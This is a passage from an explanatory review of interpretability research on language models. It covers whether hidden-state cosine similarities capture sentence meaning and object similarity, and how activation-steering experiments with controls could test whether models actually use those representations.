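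- "The author saved the lawyer", which has the same grammar but reverses who saved whom.

The 117 people in the analysis judged the sentence with the same meaning to be more similar to the original. But in all four models (BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B), the original's hidden states were more similar to those of the sentence with the reversed meaning. Both alternatives use the original nouns and verb, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the difference.

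The models might still have represented who did what, because a hidden state can contain information that barely affects its cosine similarity with other hidden states. Suppose a sentence's hidden state has just two numbers. The first is 3 if the sentence is active and −3 if it is passive, and the second is 1 if the lawyer did the saving and −1 if the author did.

| Sentence | Hidden state | Cosine with the first |
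|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author | (3, 1) | 1 |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | (−3, 1) | −0.8 |
| The author saved the lawyer | (3, −1) | 0.8 |

The sentences with opposite meanings have the higher cosine similarity because grammar contributes nine times as much as meaning. But the second number still shows who saved whom, and a later layer of the model could use it. If that layer multiplied the first number by 0.1 before comparing the sentences, the one with the same meaning would become the more similar. This is also why Marjieh and colleagues could predict human ratings of photographs much better after learning a separate weight for each number in BERT's embeddings.

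To look for this kind of information, Denning and colleagues made 1,200 more complicated sentences, such as "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained linear classifiers to decide whether two sentences assigned the same roles to the man and the woman, then tested them on grammatical structures absent from the training data. Although a classifier could ignore most of the hidden state, accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best layer, in GPT-2, had slightly higher accuracy overall, but it ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the structures.

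The evidence was clearer in BERT's attention heads than in its hidden states. An attention head is a part of a layer that determines how much each word's new hidden state draws on each of the other words. In one head, the verb consistently gave more weight to the person who did the action than to the person who received it, across most of the sentence structures. A classifier using this head's weights was right 79% of the time. BERT therefore represented who did what, but the information was hard to find in its hidden states, and a researcher who compared only those would have missed it.

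The researchers chose not to ask the models to judge the sentences, and left out instruction-tuned models, because they wanted to know what a model learns from word prediction alone. The study therefore doesn't show that language models would judge these sentences differently from people. A current model might well say that the active and passive sentences mean the same thing, even if its hidden states for them were far apart.

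### Changing the activations

Even a perfect correlation between answers and hidden states wouldn't show that the model uses the measured similarities to answer. In the study of eight models, the hidden states of other models correlated at .74 with a model's own, although they couldn't have influenced it. The models presumably resemble each other because they learned from similar text. A model's answers and its cosines could likewise have a common cause without one depending on the other. Schiekiera and colleagues recognise this and suggest changing or removing particular activations to see whether the answers change as predicted.

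In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied activation vectors that contained information about verb bias, a verb's tendency to appear in one sentence structure rather than another. Editing the vectors to change this bias changed the model's preferences for sentence structures. The vectors also contained signals about the model's prediction errors, but the model didn't use those signals when it produced sentences. A probe could have found both kinds of information, but only the edits showed which kind the model used.

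Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, come closest to the experiment that similarity research needs. They had two versions of Gemma 2 and one of Qwen2.5 choose which of two objects was more similar to a third. The 46 objects were all round, and 25 were artificial while 21 were fruits or vegetables. Neither group was generally larger, so judging by size often gave a different answer from judging by kind.

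The team tried to make the models compare objects by size or by kind, either by telling them to in the prompt or by keeping the prompt neutral and editing the hidden states. One kind of edit averages the hidden states for each of two contrasting types of prompt, then adds the difference between the averages to the model's activations. Another copies a hidden state from a prompt that explains the task into one that doesn't. A third uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a hidden state into features that researchers can turn up or down.

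Instructions in the prompt worked better than edits to hidden states, both at producing correct choices and at making the models' maps resemble people's. Without either, the models tended to judge objects by kind. Agreement with people on size was poor with every method. The weaker results for edits don't rule out a role for hidden states in similarity judgments, since an edit may miss the right layer or direction. The study also differed slightly from what Schiekiera and colleagues propose, because it tried to change how a model compares objects in general rather than where a particular object lies among the others.

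To test that, researchers could first find a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to size. Suppose a cherry is at 0 in this direction, an orange at 1 and a melon at 3, and the three fruits are otherwise equally far apart. The orange's squared distance in this direction is 1 from the cherry and 4 from the melon. If the researchers edit the hidden state for "orange" to move it to 2.5, the squared distances become 6.25 and 0.25. The model should then switch from judging an orange more similar to a cherry to judging it more similar to a melon. Its judgment of how similar cherries and melons are to each other should stay the same.

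Such an experiment needs controls. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares its edits with equally large changes in random directions, because any big enough disturbance can alter a model's answers. Editing a property that shouldn't matter would also help. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), edits to two concepts linked to jealousy shifted a model's jealousy scores, while edits to the concept of a weekday had little effect. The same paper discusses redundancy. If a model stores information in several places, removing it from one layer may change nothing even though the model uses it. Researchers should therefore also try editing several layers at once.

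*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that different edits can have the same effect on behaviour, so an edit that works may not identify the representation the model normally uses. As a precaution, researchers could insert a hidden state that the model produces naturally. For example, they could record the state for "orange" in a story about an orange as large as a melon, then insert it into an ordinary similarity question. They should repeat the test in several prompts, because *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that the same edit can have opposite effects in different contexts.

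If the orange moved as predicted, the model would be using its representation of size, but it might still not be using the cosines that studies normally measure. A plain cosine weights every direction equally, but the model may weight some more than others. Researchers could check this by making equally large edits for size, colour, kind and other properties. If the cosines are the right measure, the changes in the model's judgments should match the changes in the cosines for every property. If size has much more effect than the cosines predict and colour much less, researchers could use those differences to reweight the hidden states to match the model's judgments better.
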